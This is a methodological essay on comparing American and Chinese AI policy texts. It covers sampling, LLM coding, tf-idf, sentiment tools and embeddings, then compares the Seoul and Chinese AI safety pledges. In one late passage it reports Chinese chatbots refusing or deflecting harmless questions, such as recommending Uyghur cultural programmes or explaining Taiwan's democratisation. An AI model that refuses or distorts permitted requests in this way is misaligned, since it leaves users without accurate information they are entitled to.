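Neither method can correct for how the Chinese texts were chosen. Suppose China has issued 1,000 relevant documents and translators chose 100 of them partly because they addressed this topic. If 60 of those 100 address it but only 10 percent of the other 900 do, the true Chinese share is (60 + 90) / 1,000 = 15 percent, which is below the American 20 percent. The archive would put the Chinese share at 60 percent, three times the American one. Researchers would have to sample the untranslated documents to discover this error, because no weighting of the 100 translated texts could reveal it.

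Coding errors can also produce a false contrast. Suppose the topic appears in 20 percent of each country's documents and a language model detects it every time. But the model also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other American documents and 25 percent of the other Chinese ones, perhaps because Chinese texts contain more general language about governance. The measured rates would then be 24 percent for the United States and 40 percent for China. To correct these figures, a researcher needs the error rate for each country, which means checking a sample of Chinese documents by hand.

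### Digital Policy Alert

Digital Policy Alert, the database that supplied some of the texts for the study of 44 documents, is organised around changes in policy. It has recorded over 16,000 changes since 2021 in more than 50 jurisdictions, using official sources and a two-step review. It follows each measure from draft and consultation to adoption and, in some cases, removal, so users can see a draft and its final version as stages of one measure. However, the number of changes measures how active governments are, and many small amendments could count for more than one major law.

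Each entry has fields for the country, policy area, type of instrument, economic activity, level and branch of government, and status. Researchers can easily select all Chinese measures of a certain type, but the codes need to be interpreted as carefully as AGORA's. For example, Digital Policy Alert classifies the second edition of TC260's guide as a "cybersecurity regulation" in the policy area "data governance", which a reader could mistake for a binding rule on data. AGORA files version 1.0 as "enacted" and mainly for the private sector. A researcher who combined the two databases would have a regulation and an enacted document, although both are editions of the same voluntary guide.

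The organisation has also compared AI rules more closely. *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) sets out a common list of the elements such rules contain, including whom they regulate and what they require. Alongside it, Digital Policy Alert published a series of findings from eleven AI rulebooks. One covers how governments prioritise the different AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and another covers the ten policy areas from which governments draw their AI rules.

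This method is better than AGORA's tags for working out who must do what. AGORA's "evaluation" tag covers any text that requires or encourages testing AI systems. A coder using the handbook also records whether the duty falls on a developer, a provider or someone else. The same researchers relied on this kind of detail to find that the United States tends to prohibit practices where China licenses systems.

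Eleven rulebooks can be read in full, but they are too few to support percentages. The OECD principles also raise a problem of equivalence, because China is not an OECD member and a Chinese duty to protect the political order has no obvious place among them. AGORA and MIT's map are most useful for suggesting where a topic appears in a large body of mainly American text, while Digital Policy Alert's approach is better suited to showing how two particular rules differ.

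### Language models as coders

Human coding is slow, and MIT's map shows how far one language model can extend it. Whether the results are good enough depends partly on how well people do the same job. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes a test, based on 14 political science papers, in which 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers applied the same codebooks. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another.

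People and models also had trouble with the same texts, and clearer instructions reduced disagreement among both the students and the more capable models. This suggests that researchers could improve a codebook with little effort by running several models on a sample, checking the passages where the models' codes differ, and rewriting unclear definitions before anyone codes the full corpus.

Evidence on Chinese comes from a different kind of text. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) tested models on coding the structure of stories told in Mandarin. The best model reached a kappa of 0.79 with human coders, compared with 0.87 between humans. Having the model code first and a person check the result cut the time needed by about 65 percent. The Chinese language is therefore not much of an obstacle. But most readers can recognise a story's beginning and goal,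 while a policy coder may have to know that "opinions" are instructions or that a phrase comes from an earlier Party decision.

Studies that compare originals with translations give mixed results. *SWARM* (2026) tested how well models detect Russian propaganda in search results machine-translated from eight languages into English. Using the original text instead changed the models' F1 by at most 0.02. (F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a coder misses relevant texts or marks irrelevant ones.) Speakers of the languages checked 78 translations and found none that seriously distorted the meaning.

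*Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026) tested models on Luxembourgish news comments. DeepSeek scored highest on the original comments, while the other models did slightly better on translations into English, French or German, possibly because their training data contained little Luxembourgish. That explanation would not apply to Chinese, which is one of the languages models handle best.

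Translation did more harm in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). GPT-4o predicted European Parliament votes from speeches with 84 percent accuracy when given the originals and 76 to 78 percent when given translations. The drop may come mostly from losing the original language rather than from changes in meaning. A speech in Hungarian or Danish shows where the speaker probably comes from, which helps to predict the vote.

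For Chinese policy, the effect of translation will probably depend on the category. A duty to label AI-made images should be clear in almost any competent translation, but translation may change whether a passage is coded as "safety" or "security". An overall agreement score can hide this. Suppose a model codes 200 passages in Chinese and marks 60 as concerning security. When it codes the English translations, it drops 18 of those and adds 2 others, leaving 44. The codes agree on 180 passages, or 90 percent, but the share about security falls from 30 to 22 percent because 18 of the 20 changes go in the same direction.

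A study of Chinese policy can test for this by running the same model and codebook on both versions of a sample. A bilingual reader then needs to check only the passages whose codes differ, 20 in this example, and decide whether the translator or the model caused each difference.

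## Counting words in English and Chinese policy texts

A computer can compare policy documents by counting their words, so nobody has to define categories in a codebook. A program also treats every text the same way. But English and Chinese usually need different programs, so a measured difference between the two countries' documents may come from the software.

In *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, Hine and Floridi (2022) combined word counts with a close reading of the US and Chinese governments' AI policies. They hoped the counts would make the reading more objective.

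### Choosing the texts

Hine and Floridi found the national documents through a literature review. Their 16 American texts date from 2016 to 2021 and include executive orders, research plans, a defence strategy, congressional texts and the report of the National Security Commission on AI. The four Chinese texts are the State Council's 2017 plan, the industry ministry's three-year action plan, a white paper on standards and excerpts from the 14th Five-Year Plan.

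They also collected 28 local Chinese plans, mostly by searching Google for each province's name with the phrase *xin yidai rengong zhineng* (新一代人工智能, "new generation artificial intelligence"). That phrase comes from the titles of the national plans, so the search favoured local plans that use the same wording, but the sample also includes Heilongjiang's plan, whose title omits "new generation".

### Splitting Chinese into words

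Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program has to decide where each word ends. Hine and Floridi used *jieba*, a free program that looks up the possible words in a dictionary and chooses the most probable way to divide the sentence.

According to its documentation, the Chinese word-segmentation program *jieba*, with its standard dictionary, splits *chuangxinban* (创新办, "innovation office") into "innovation" and "office", and *yunjisuan* (云计算, "cloud computing") into "cloud" and "computing". A count of "innovation" would therefore include every mention of the office. Researchers can prevent this by adding policy terms to the dictionary.

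English uses several word forms for one idea. The word list in Hine and Floridi's appendix counts "innovate" and "innovation" separately, and does the same for "develop" and "development". In Chinese, *chuangxin* covers the first pair and *fazhan* the second. The list also has "safe", "safety" and "security", all of which can translate *anquan*. American documents could therefore look less consistent than Chinese ones even if both governments wrote about the same subjects. Reducing English words to their stems before counting would remove part of this effect.

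### How tf-idf scores a word

The most frequent words in a text are often uninformative, so Hine and Floridi used tf-idf, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It gives a high score to words that are common in one document but rare in a reference collection. Programming Historian's *Analyzing Documents with TF-IDF* traces the method to a 1972 paper by Karen Spärck Jones. NLTK, the free toolkit that Hine and Floridi used for the American texts, includes this version of the formula:

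tf-idf = (uses of the word in the document / all words in the document) × ln(documents in the collection / documents containing the word)

Suppose a policy document has 1,000 words. The table shows how three of those words score against a collection of four policy documents and against one of 10,000 general texts.

| Word | Uses in the document | Policy documents containing it | Score against policy documents | General texts containing it | Score against general texts |
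|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 20 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 500 | 0.060 |
| Standards | 10 | 3 of 4 | 0.003 | 1,000 | 0.023 |
| Chips | 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.007 | 200 | 0.020 |

"Innovation" has a tf-idf score of zero when the comparison collection is the four policy documents, because all four contain the word and the logarithm of 1 is zero. It ranks first when the collection is general texts. The choice of collection therefore determines whether tf-idf gives low or high scores to the words that policy documents share.

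Hine and Floridi do not say which collection of texts they scored the documents against for either country. The keyword function in *jieba* returns 20 words by default, and they kept 20 for each document. According to a Chinese developer's guide, *如何生成自定义的逆向文件频率(IDF)文本语料库*, the function uses a ready-made table of word frequencies from a large body of other texts unless the user replaces it. If Hine and Floridi used that table for the Chinese documents but scored the American ones against each other, the method would have favoured words that the documents share in Chinese and suppressed them in English.

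Their appendix offers some evidence against this. It lists "artificial" and "intelligence", which would score zero if the 16 American documents were the only collection and all contained them. But the list also includes words added from the Chinese results, so these two may have come from there. Their published code should settle the question.

### Seven shared words

Hine and Floridi listed the 20 highest-scoring words in each document. Seven words appeared in at least 75 percent of the Chinese national documents, while no word reached that share in the American ones. (They presumably mean the top-20 lists, since "artificial" must occur in nearly every American text.) They concluded that the Chinese documents have a more consistent focus.

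The threshold is much easier to reach with four documents than with 16. A word must appear on three of the four Chinese lists or 12 of the 16 American ones. The table shows the probability of each, assuming a word has the same, independent chance of appearing on each list.

| Chance of making each list | At least 3 of 4 | At least 12 of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.05 | Under 0.0001 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
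| 75% | 0.74 | 0.63 |

If each country had 50 words with an even chance of appearing in any given document, the two sets of documents would be equally consistent, but about 16 words would pass the Chinese threshold and only about two the American one. Real words do not appear at random like this. Still, when the sets differ so much in size, finding seven Chinese words that pass and no American ones is weak evidence that the Chinese documents are more consistent.

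A fairer test would use four American documents at a time. For each of the 1,820 ways to choose four documents from the 16, a program could count the words that appear on at least three of the four lists. If these groups often shared seven or more words, the contrast would disappear.

The averages support Hine and Floridi more than they first appear to. The Chinese lists contain 53 different words, or 13.25 per document, and the American lists contain 206, or 12.9 per document. Hine and Floridi treat these averages as similar, but the average normally falls as a set grows, because later lists repeat words from earlier ones. The American set is four times as large and has nearly the same average, so its lists probably overlap less. If almost all 320 places on the American lists held real words, a random group of four American documents would have roughly 60 to 74 different words, compared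 with 53 in the Chinese group.

The American texts probably have a more varied vocabulary, partly because of English word forms and partly because of who wrote them. The American texts come from three administrations, Congress, the Pentagon and a standards agency, and the appendix includes words such as "subcommittee" and "commission" that reflect the author more than the subject. Two of the four Chinese documents are a plan and the ministry's programme for carrying it out, both from 2017. Chinese policy may still be more consistent, but showing that would require comparing similar American and Chinese documents, which these counts do not do.

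### Slogans

Hine and Floridi also compared American texts over time. In two documents from Trump's first term that built on an Obama-era research plan, they found significant increases in the use of "American", "leadership" and "partnerships". In one of them, "R&D" rose while "research" and "development" fell, which they say may be partly because the abbreviation replaced the full words.

The word list has 95 entries. Testing all of them at the usual 5 percent significance level would produce about five apparent changes by chance. Words also cluster, since a passage about partnerships tends to repeat "partnership", so a test that treats each use as independent will find too many changes.

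They call many of the leading American words rhetorical flourishes and say the Chinese documents focus on industry, technology and innovation. But "innovation" can be a slogan too. Chinese plans repeat the formula "innovation-driven", and officials may include it whatever the plan is about. If a plan uses *chuangxin* ("innovation") 100 times and 40 are in set phrases, the other 60 are better evidence of what the plan covers. A researcher could publish both counts, and do the same for American formulas such as "American leadership".

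Counts of country names are easier to interpret, provided someone reads the sentences.

| Document | Rival named | Mentions | Share of all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama report on AI and the economy | China | 3 | 0.013% |
| National Security Commission on AI, full report | China | 205 | 0.081% |
| Its executive summary | China | 6 | 0.190% |
| Chinese white paper on AI standards | America | 8 | 0.025% |

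Among the Chinese national documents, only the white paper mentions America. Hine and Floridi found that it usually does so alongside the EU or Japan, or when discussing NIST's work on standards. Two local plans name America only in references to the Cleveland Medical Center and Utah State University. The Obama report mentions China partly because Chinese students are better at mathematics.

The security commission's report is openly competitive, but the Chinese set has no equivalent text on national security. The figures therefore support only the conclusion that Chinese civilian AI plans rarely mention the United States.

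A newer approach classifies how each country describes the other. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026) uses a language model to do this for more than 100,000 documents from 2001 to 2025, and finds that the two sides' views of the rivalry hardened at different times. Unlike a word count, a model can distinguish a reference to a hospital in Cleveland from a warning about a rival.

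### Sentiment scores

Hine and Floridi measured sentiment with a Google service that gives each document a score for how positive it is and a magnitude for how much emotion it contains. They report that the American documents have a more even balance of positive and negative language and more emotional language for their length, while the Chinese national ones are largely positive. The article does not include the scores.

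The service accepts both languages, but a score of 0.4 may not mean the same thing in each. The training data may include more product reviews in one language and more news in the other, and policy language is unlike both kinds of text. A program might classify *great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation*, a standard political phrase, as enthusiasm, and "threat" in an American legal definition as distress.

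Researchers can check the scale by scoring passages that exist in both languages, such as those in TC260's safety framework. Suppose the Chinese versions average 0.5 and the English versions 0.3. A gap of 0.2 between Chinese and American policies could then come entirely from the tool. Subtracting 0.2 from every Chinese score would correct this only roughly, because the error may be larger for slogans than for technical passages.

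Even with a common scale, the type of document would affect the results. A plan that lists goals will sound more positive than a commission's report on dangers, whichever countries they come from.

### Copied wording in local plans

Hine and Floridi also looked for wording that the 28 local plans share with the industry ministry's action plan. Their program marked text as a match when at least 70 percent of its characters agreed with the ministry's wording. It found 544 matches of at least four characters. Hine and Floridi removed 126 that were only "by 2020" (到2020年), leaving 418 that they call substantial, or about 15 per local plan.

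Many of the copied passages are section headings or ideological statements, but some are longer. Shenzhen and Nansha, a district of Guangzhou, copied a whole section on healthcare research, and Guangzhou and Hubei copied one on building industrial ecosystems. The authors suggest that local officials may have copied text as a formality, to show loyalty to the Party.

The figure of 418 is a poor measure of how much text was copied. A match can be as short as four characters, the length of the Chinese term for artificial intelligence, so a copied heading counts as much as a copied section. A better measure would be the share of each local plan's characters that appear in long matches.

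The 70 percent threshold can also hide important changes. "By 2020" and "by 2025" agree in five of six characters, or 83 percent, so a provincial text that postponed a target by five years could still count as a match. For policy texts, a program should report changes in dates, sums and verbs separately.

It is also hard to tell where shared wording came from. The action plan was written to carry out the State Council's plan, so a province could have taken a phrase from that earlier plan. Provinces could also have copied each other. Comparing publication dates and adding the State Council's plan to the search would narrow the possibilities.

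Copying shows that local officials had the national text in front of them, but it does not show that they were indifferent. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* predicts that ambitious officials will study the wording of a later national plan closely for signs of what Beijing will favour. Officials who want central support have good reason to repeat the ministry's phrases, whether or not they intend to do the work. American texts would be a useful baseline, because legislators in different states also borrow from each other's bills.

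To judge commitment, Hine and Floridi looked at some results. Hunan aimed for an AI industry worth 10 billion yuan by 2021 and appears to have reached that in 2020. Heilongjiang wanted 5 billion yuan by 2020, but a minor political party described shortages of investment and research capacity there. For Guangdong, they cited the release of a cancer diagnosis tool alongside the province's 2018 goal of developing medical imaging with Tencent. The report they cite for the tool dates from 2017, so the 2018 plan cannot have led to its release.

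The study has no American state or city documents to compare with the Chinese local plans. Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War* describes research by Lin Zhu, Wilson Wong, Alfred Wu and Minqiang Zhu that covers both national and local policy, using 200 official documents from 2016 to July 2024. They found that the two national governments are diverging while local governments are adopting similar solutions. If that is right, comparing only national texts will overstate the differences between the countries.

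### Counts that readers cannot trace

Hine and Floridi name their national documents and publish their code, so readers can find the weak points in their counts. This is much harder with Du's *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a doctoral dissertation posted as a preprint. The dissertation compares AI governance in the EU, the United States and China with the work of the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards. One of its tables counts mentions of Chinese governance bodies.

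| Type of body | Mentions | Printed share | Share of the actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Governance Committee | 112 | 39.7% | 38.4% |
| Sectoral AI Regulatory Commissions | 84 | 29.8% | 28.8% |
| Provincial AI Development Councils | 52 | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Central-Local Coordination Mechanisms | 32 | 11.4% | 11.0% |
| Industry Advisory Groups | 12 | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| **Total** | **292** | **103.6%** | **100%** |

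The printed percentages add up to 103.6, too far from 100 to be a rounding error. They almost exactly match percentages calculated from a total of 282, so someone was probably off by ten when adding up the mentions. The error barely changes the ranking of the Chinese bodies. Three other tables in the dissertation, on the EU and the IEEE, also total more than 103 percent, which suggests that nobody checked the sums.

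A bigger problem is that it is unclear what the rows refer to. The first may mean the expert committee that issued China's 2019 AI governance principles. That committee advises the government and does not regulate companies. The next two are generic labels that could cover many bodies. Even the CAC has no row of its own.

Most of the sources are identified just as vaguely. For this table Du lists the 2017 plan, "Chinese State Council AI Governance Guidelines", "Sectoral AI Regulatory Frameworks" and "National Technical Standardization Documents". Only the first identifies a particular text. The methods chapter has a longer list, but under China it includes testing standards attributed to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency. Du also selected only sources available in English, so translators chose some of the words being counted.

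The dissertation's total for China doesn't match its tables either. An appendix gives 364 coded mentions "across all categories", but that is the total of the table on regulatory approaches alone. It excludes the 292 mentions of governance bodies.

Du writes in the abstract that China "overwhelmingly emphasizes binding legislation". In that table, binding legislation accounts for 37.9 percent of mentions for China, 35.7 percent for the EU and 13.6 percent for the United States, so by this measure China is far above the United States but hardly different from the EU. The percentages are based on counts of mentions, so a non-binding plan that calls for new laws five times would add five to the count without creating any law.

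The dissertation may still be right that China regulates more through binding rules than the United States does. The rules themselves would be better evidence for that claim than these counts, because readers cannot trace the counts back to particular passages.

### Translating first

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by translating all the Chinese texts into English before counting. They can then use the same program to split every text into words, calculate tf-idf weights from a single collection and score sentiment with the same model.

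The translation tests described earlier did not use Chinese policy texts, but they suggest that how much translation distorts the results depends on the task. Word counts are especially sensitive to a translator's word choices. The action plan uses *shuangchuang* (双创), short for "innovation and entrepreneurship". Hine and Floridi prefer "double initiating" to "double innovation", the translation they attribute to New America, the think tank that then published DigiChina. If a document used the term 30 times, "double innovation" would add 30 to its count of "innovation" and "double initiating" would add none.

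The counts would be more stable if translators used one English term for each important Chinese term, such as *anquan*. Researchers can also run the analysis on two translations and drop any result that appears in only one.

### Comparing meanings with embeddings

Multilingual embeddings make it possible to compare passages without translating them. A language model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, after training that places passages with similar meanings close together even if they are in different languages. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

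similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If an American passage has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and a Chinese one has (0.6, 0.8), both have length 1 and their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A second Chinese passage at (0, 1) would score 0.6, so the first Chinese passage is the closer match.

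A multilingual embedding model would match an American and a Chinese passage on labelling AI-made images even if one uses "watermark" and the other "implicit identifier". It also avoids the need to divide Chinese into dictionary words, though the model still splits text into smaller units internally. However, passages on the same subject can get a high similarity score even when their legal effect differs. For example, "providers shall label images" and "providers are encouraged to label images" may score as similar, although only the first creates a duty.

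Some models also place passages in the same language closer together than passages with the same meaning. Chinese documents would then look consistent with one another simply because they are in Chinese.

Researchers can use official translations to test for both problems. A researcher could take 200 Chinese passages, mix their official English translations with several thousand other English passages, and record how often the model ranks the correct translation as the closest match. If it matches 180 correctly, its accuracy is 90 percent, but the 20 failures matter more than that average if most of them concern *anquan*. In a second test, the researcher should change one word of legal force in each passage and check whether the similarity falls.

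### Sorting policies by instrument

Chinese-language research on technology policy often classifies what a government does instead of the words it uses. Many of these studies adapt Roy Rothwell and Walter Zegveld's 1980s scheme, which divides policy instruments into three types. The documents already discussed include examples of these types from both countries.

| Instrument | What the government does | American example | Chinese example |
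|---|---|---|---|
| Supply (供给型) | Provides money, training or infrastructure | Research funding and scholarships in a 2021 innovation bill | Subsidies for AI firms that moved to Nanjing |
| Environment (环境型) | Sets the rules and conditions for companies | 2020 guidance on regulating AI applications | 2021 draft rules on recommendation algorithms |
| Demand (需求型) | Buys technology or helps create a market | 2020 order promoting AI in federal agencies | Public procurement in the "AI Plus" opinions |

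The middle category, "environmental" instruments, includes regulation, tax rules and intellectual property. In translation, the name is easy to misread as referring to pollution.

Coding texts by policy instrument handles slogans better than counting words does. A coder can leave out "innovation-driven development" because it names no instrument, but would count a subsidy even if the passage never mentions innovation. This coding also distinguishes between two policies that both "support AI" when one funds laboratories and the other buys finished products.

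But the shares depend on what the coder counts. If a Chinese plan lists 30 separate training measures and an American act puts the same measures in one section, coding by item gives China 30 supply instruments and the United States one. Coders also need a separate code for legal force, because the American bill and the Chinese draft rules in the table were only proposals at the time, whereas Nanjing was already offering its subsidies.

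## Two sets of company safety pledges

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which make several of the same promises in similar words. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) sees a "surprising consensus" among developers in the two countries. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, replies that the Chinese companies use the shared words to mean something different.

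### The two texts

Britain and South Korea, the hosts of the summit, announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine of the 16 signatories were American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The others came from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Canada, France and China, so a researcher who uses the pledge as the American half of a comparison should look at the American signatories separately. The only Chinese signatory was Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Its chief executive called robust safety measures "imperative" in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

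*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from the governments of the UK and the Republic of Korea, has eight numbered paragraphs and a list of current best practices. Each company promises to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" and explain what the company will do if a model reaches them. If nothing can bring the risk back below the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model.

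The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six commitments, on safety teams, model testing, data, infrastructure, transparency and research. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) dates the signing to 24 December 2024. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and the state-owned China Mobile. The alliance has close ties to the industry ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

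| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | British and South Korean governments | AI Industry Alliance and CAICT |
| First signatories | 16, one of them Chinese | 17, all Chinese |
| Later signatories | 4 in February 2025 | 5 by July 2025 |
| Models covered | Only the most advanced general-purpose models | AI models in general |
| Task with a deadline | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | None in the text |
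| If a risk stays too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | Not stated |

The four companies that joined the Seoul commitments later were Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, according to MLex (2025). MiniMax and 01.AI had already signed the Chinese pledge, which brings the number of companies that have signed both to three.

AGORA holds both texts, but its coding makes them look less alike than they are. It lists the Seoul text as "not yet enacted" and the Chinese one as "enacted", although both are voluntary pledges that companies have signed. A search for enacted documents would find only the Chinese pledge. A search for DeepSeek would miss the Chinese pledge, because AGORA's copy of the text from the China AI Industry Alliance gives the company's name as "DeepQuest". MiniMax appears there as "Xiyu" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything", so a reader could easily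 overlook that these two companies signed both pledges.

### Four clauses side by side

In the next table, the English text of the Chinese clauses is from December 2024, and the Chinese text is from CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), as revised in July 2025. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. All four clauses come from the first five commitments, which, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the revision left unchanged.

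| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments | Their English version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | "internal and external red-teaming" for "severe and novel threats" | 发布、更新人工智能模型之前对其进行红队测试 | "rigorously test AI models prior to their release or update" |
| Openness | "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | 公开披露模型的功能、适用领域以及局限性 | "clear information about the model's capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations" |
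| Responsibility | "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" | 明确安全负责人 | "Designate leader responsible for AI safety and security" |
| Limits on risk | "thresholds at which severe risks" would be intolerable | 主动设定符合实际需求的安全风险基线 | "Proactively define realistic safety risk baselines" |

The clauses on openness are the closest match, and they are even closer in Chinese, because *gongkai pilu* (公开披露) means "publicly disclose", which is stronger than providing "clear information". The Seoul text is slightly broader because it also covers inappropriate uses.

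Both pledges call for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Under the Seoul text, testers should look for severe threats, and some of them should come from outside the company. The Chinese text mentions neither. For large models, it gives priority to reasoning, decision-making and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Dangerously wrong medical advice would clearly fall under this clause, but help with making a pathogen might not.

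The clauses on limits are the easiest to mismatch. In security work, a *jixian* (基线, "baseline") is usually a minimum standard a system must meet, while a Seoul threshold is a maximum level of risk. The Chinese clause also doesn't specify what happens if a model fails to meet the baseline. A coder who treated "baselines" and "thresholds" as equivalent would record that both texts commit to red lines, when only the Seoul text does.

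Readers of the English translation could mistake the phrase "Prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models" in the Chinese pledge's data section for a promise to censor chatbots. In Chinese, the phrase means that models must not illegally reveal business secrets, private data or files that users have uploaded.

### Singer's case for convergence

Singer writes that the two pledges have similar commitments and "sometimes identical language", and concludes that the Seoul pledge directly inspired the Chinese one. Both pledges include red-teaming, transparency about what models can and cannot do, and an internal organisation responsible for safety. They also call for research into risks and for using advanced AI to address society's problems.

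Singer is probably right about the source, but the wording alone is weaker evidence than "identical" suggests. The two English texts share terms and short phrases but no complete sentence, and any identical wording may come from a translator who had the Seoul text at hand. Better evidence came after Singer's article, when CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledge. According to Concordia AI, CAICT referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy when it encouraged companies to share their methods of evaluating risk. The pledge's sponsor was therefore using American company policies as examples.

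Singer also argues that the pledge carries more weight than an ordinary industry promise because the industry ministry backs both CAICT and the alliance. In 2019 and 2020, the alliance's working groups made recommendations and drew up a joint pledge on self-discipline. Singer writes that the recommendations became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and thinks the new pledge may foreshadow regulation too.

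This is a single precedent, and the order of events doesn't prove that the earlier pledge shaped the rules. The ministry may have planned to regulate anyway and used the pledge to prepare companies for it. Pledges can also lead to law outside China. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that legislation uses the frameworks companies published after Seoul as a source and point of reference.

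Singer also expects China to launch a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration. In late January 2025, Singer suggested that more Chinese companies might join the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined ten days later. The other 14 original signatories of the Chinese pledge, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not.

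Singer also reports clear differences. The Chinese pledge has fuller provisions on the security of data and infrastructure, such as encrypting data and regularly trying to break into the company's own systems, and a line on safety measures for open-source releases, an area in which DeepSeek and other Chinese developers are strong. The Seoul text concentrates on red lines for severe risks. Singer's explanation for this difference is that red lines could look too restrictive while Beijing is trying to show that it welcomes AI, after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that CAICT wanted promises that all 17 companies could keep, since they include a security firm, two telecoms operators and several companies that do not build the most advanced models.

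### Colville's reply

Colville's article, published at the end of July 2025, also responds to others who believed that Chinese and Western ideas of safety were converging. One was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville calls the December pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence".

To find out what the signatories mean by safety testing, Colville looks at the official standard for generative AI, whose list of 31 risks begins with violations of core socialist values. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to that standard or related ones. The standards had been in development since at least February 2024, so the companies knew what the regulator expected when they signed. They also cannot legally launch a model in China without filing it with the CAC and meeting its standards. Colville concludes that the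 standards are probably a fair guide to what "AI safety and security" means in the pledge.

This account explains the testing clause well, because the standard specifies what testers should look for, which the clause leaves out. It also reverses Singer's sequence, since the draft rule came before the pledge. The preamble gives Colville some further support, because its promise to use high-level *anquan* to protect high-quality development repeats a standard Party formula. But Singer can explain this by arguing that a foreign idea needs Chinese roots to gain legitimacy in China.

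Colville's argument is less convincing for the rest of the pledge. None of the six commitments mentions political content, and encrypting customers' data or testing servers for weaknesses has little to do with it. The standard and the pledge also come from different parts of the government, since TC260 writes its standards under the CAC and the pledge comes from bodies under the industry ministry. Companies have to satisfy the CAC in any case, but the CAC and those bodies may have different priorities.

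Two scientists who contributed to the standards had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. Colville counts this as evidence that the standards represent mainstream Chinese thinking. It could equally show that the same experts work on both political content and catastrophic risk.

Colville also leaves out the differences that Singer lists. Singer uses "strong similarity" to describe two sets of commitments, but Colville applies the phrase to how the Chinese and international AI communities think. Readers who know Singer's article only from Colville's reply would think it makes a bolder claim than it does.

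### Three chatbots

Colville also ran the chatbot test described earlier, in which models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended no Uyghur cultural exchange programmes and Alibaba's Qwen recommended some. Colville asked Zhipu's model another question, about Taiwan's democratisation, taken from the sample questions linked to the standard. The model answered that no such process existed and treated the question as one about separatism.

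The test shows that chatbots from companies that had signed the pledge could treat harmless questions as political risks. Colville reached DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, an outside provider, so a filter on DeepSeek's own website could not have produced its answer. The answer more likely came from the model's training.

The test cannot show how often this happens. On a single try, a model that avoids a question half the time is equally likely to look completely open or completely closed. Colville also did not compare the models with American or earlier Chinese ones, and the final standard did not take effect until November. Most importantly, Colville asked nothing about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so the answers are evidence of political control but not of whether the same companies also test for severe risks.

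A larger test could address the dispute by giving each model 100 political questions and 100 requests for dangerous help, ten times each. Researchers would test versions from before and after December 2024, and compare signatories' models with those of Chinese companies that did not sign the pledge. If only the signatories' models became better at refusing dangerous requests, the pledge probably affected more than political content.

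### What gives a pledge its meaning

Singer and Colville agree on most of the facts but use different evidence to interpret the pledge. Singer starts from the text and the foreign pledge it was modeled on, in which red-teaming is a search for severe threats. Colville starts from the rules that the signatories already follow, under which testing is largely a check for forbidden content. The text alone cannot settle the matter because it commits signatories to testing without specifying which dangers to test for.

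Both accounts could be right about the same company, which might test its models for political content because the CAC requires it and for help with weapons because the company itself fears a catastrophe. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found some evidence of this among CnAISDA's members. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI run evaluations for problems ranging from outputs that harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer, Elmgren and Guest add that the quality and nature of these evaluations are sometimes unclear.

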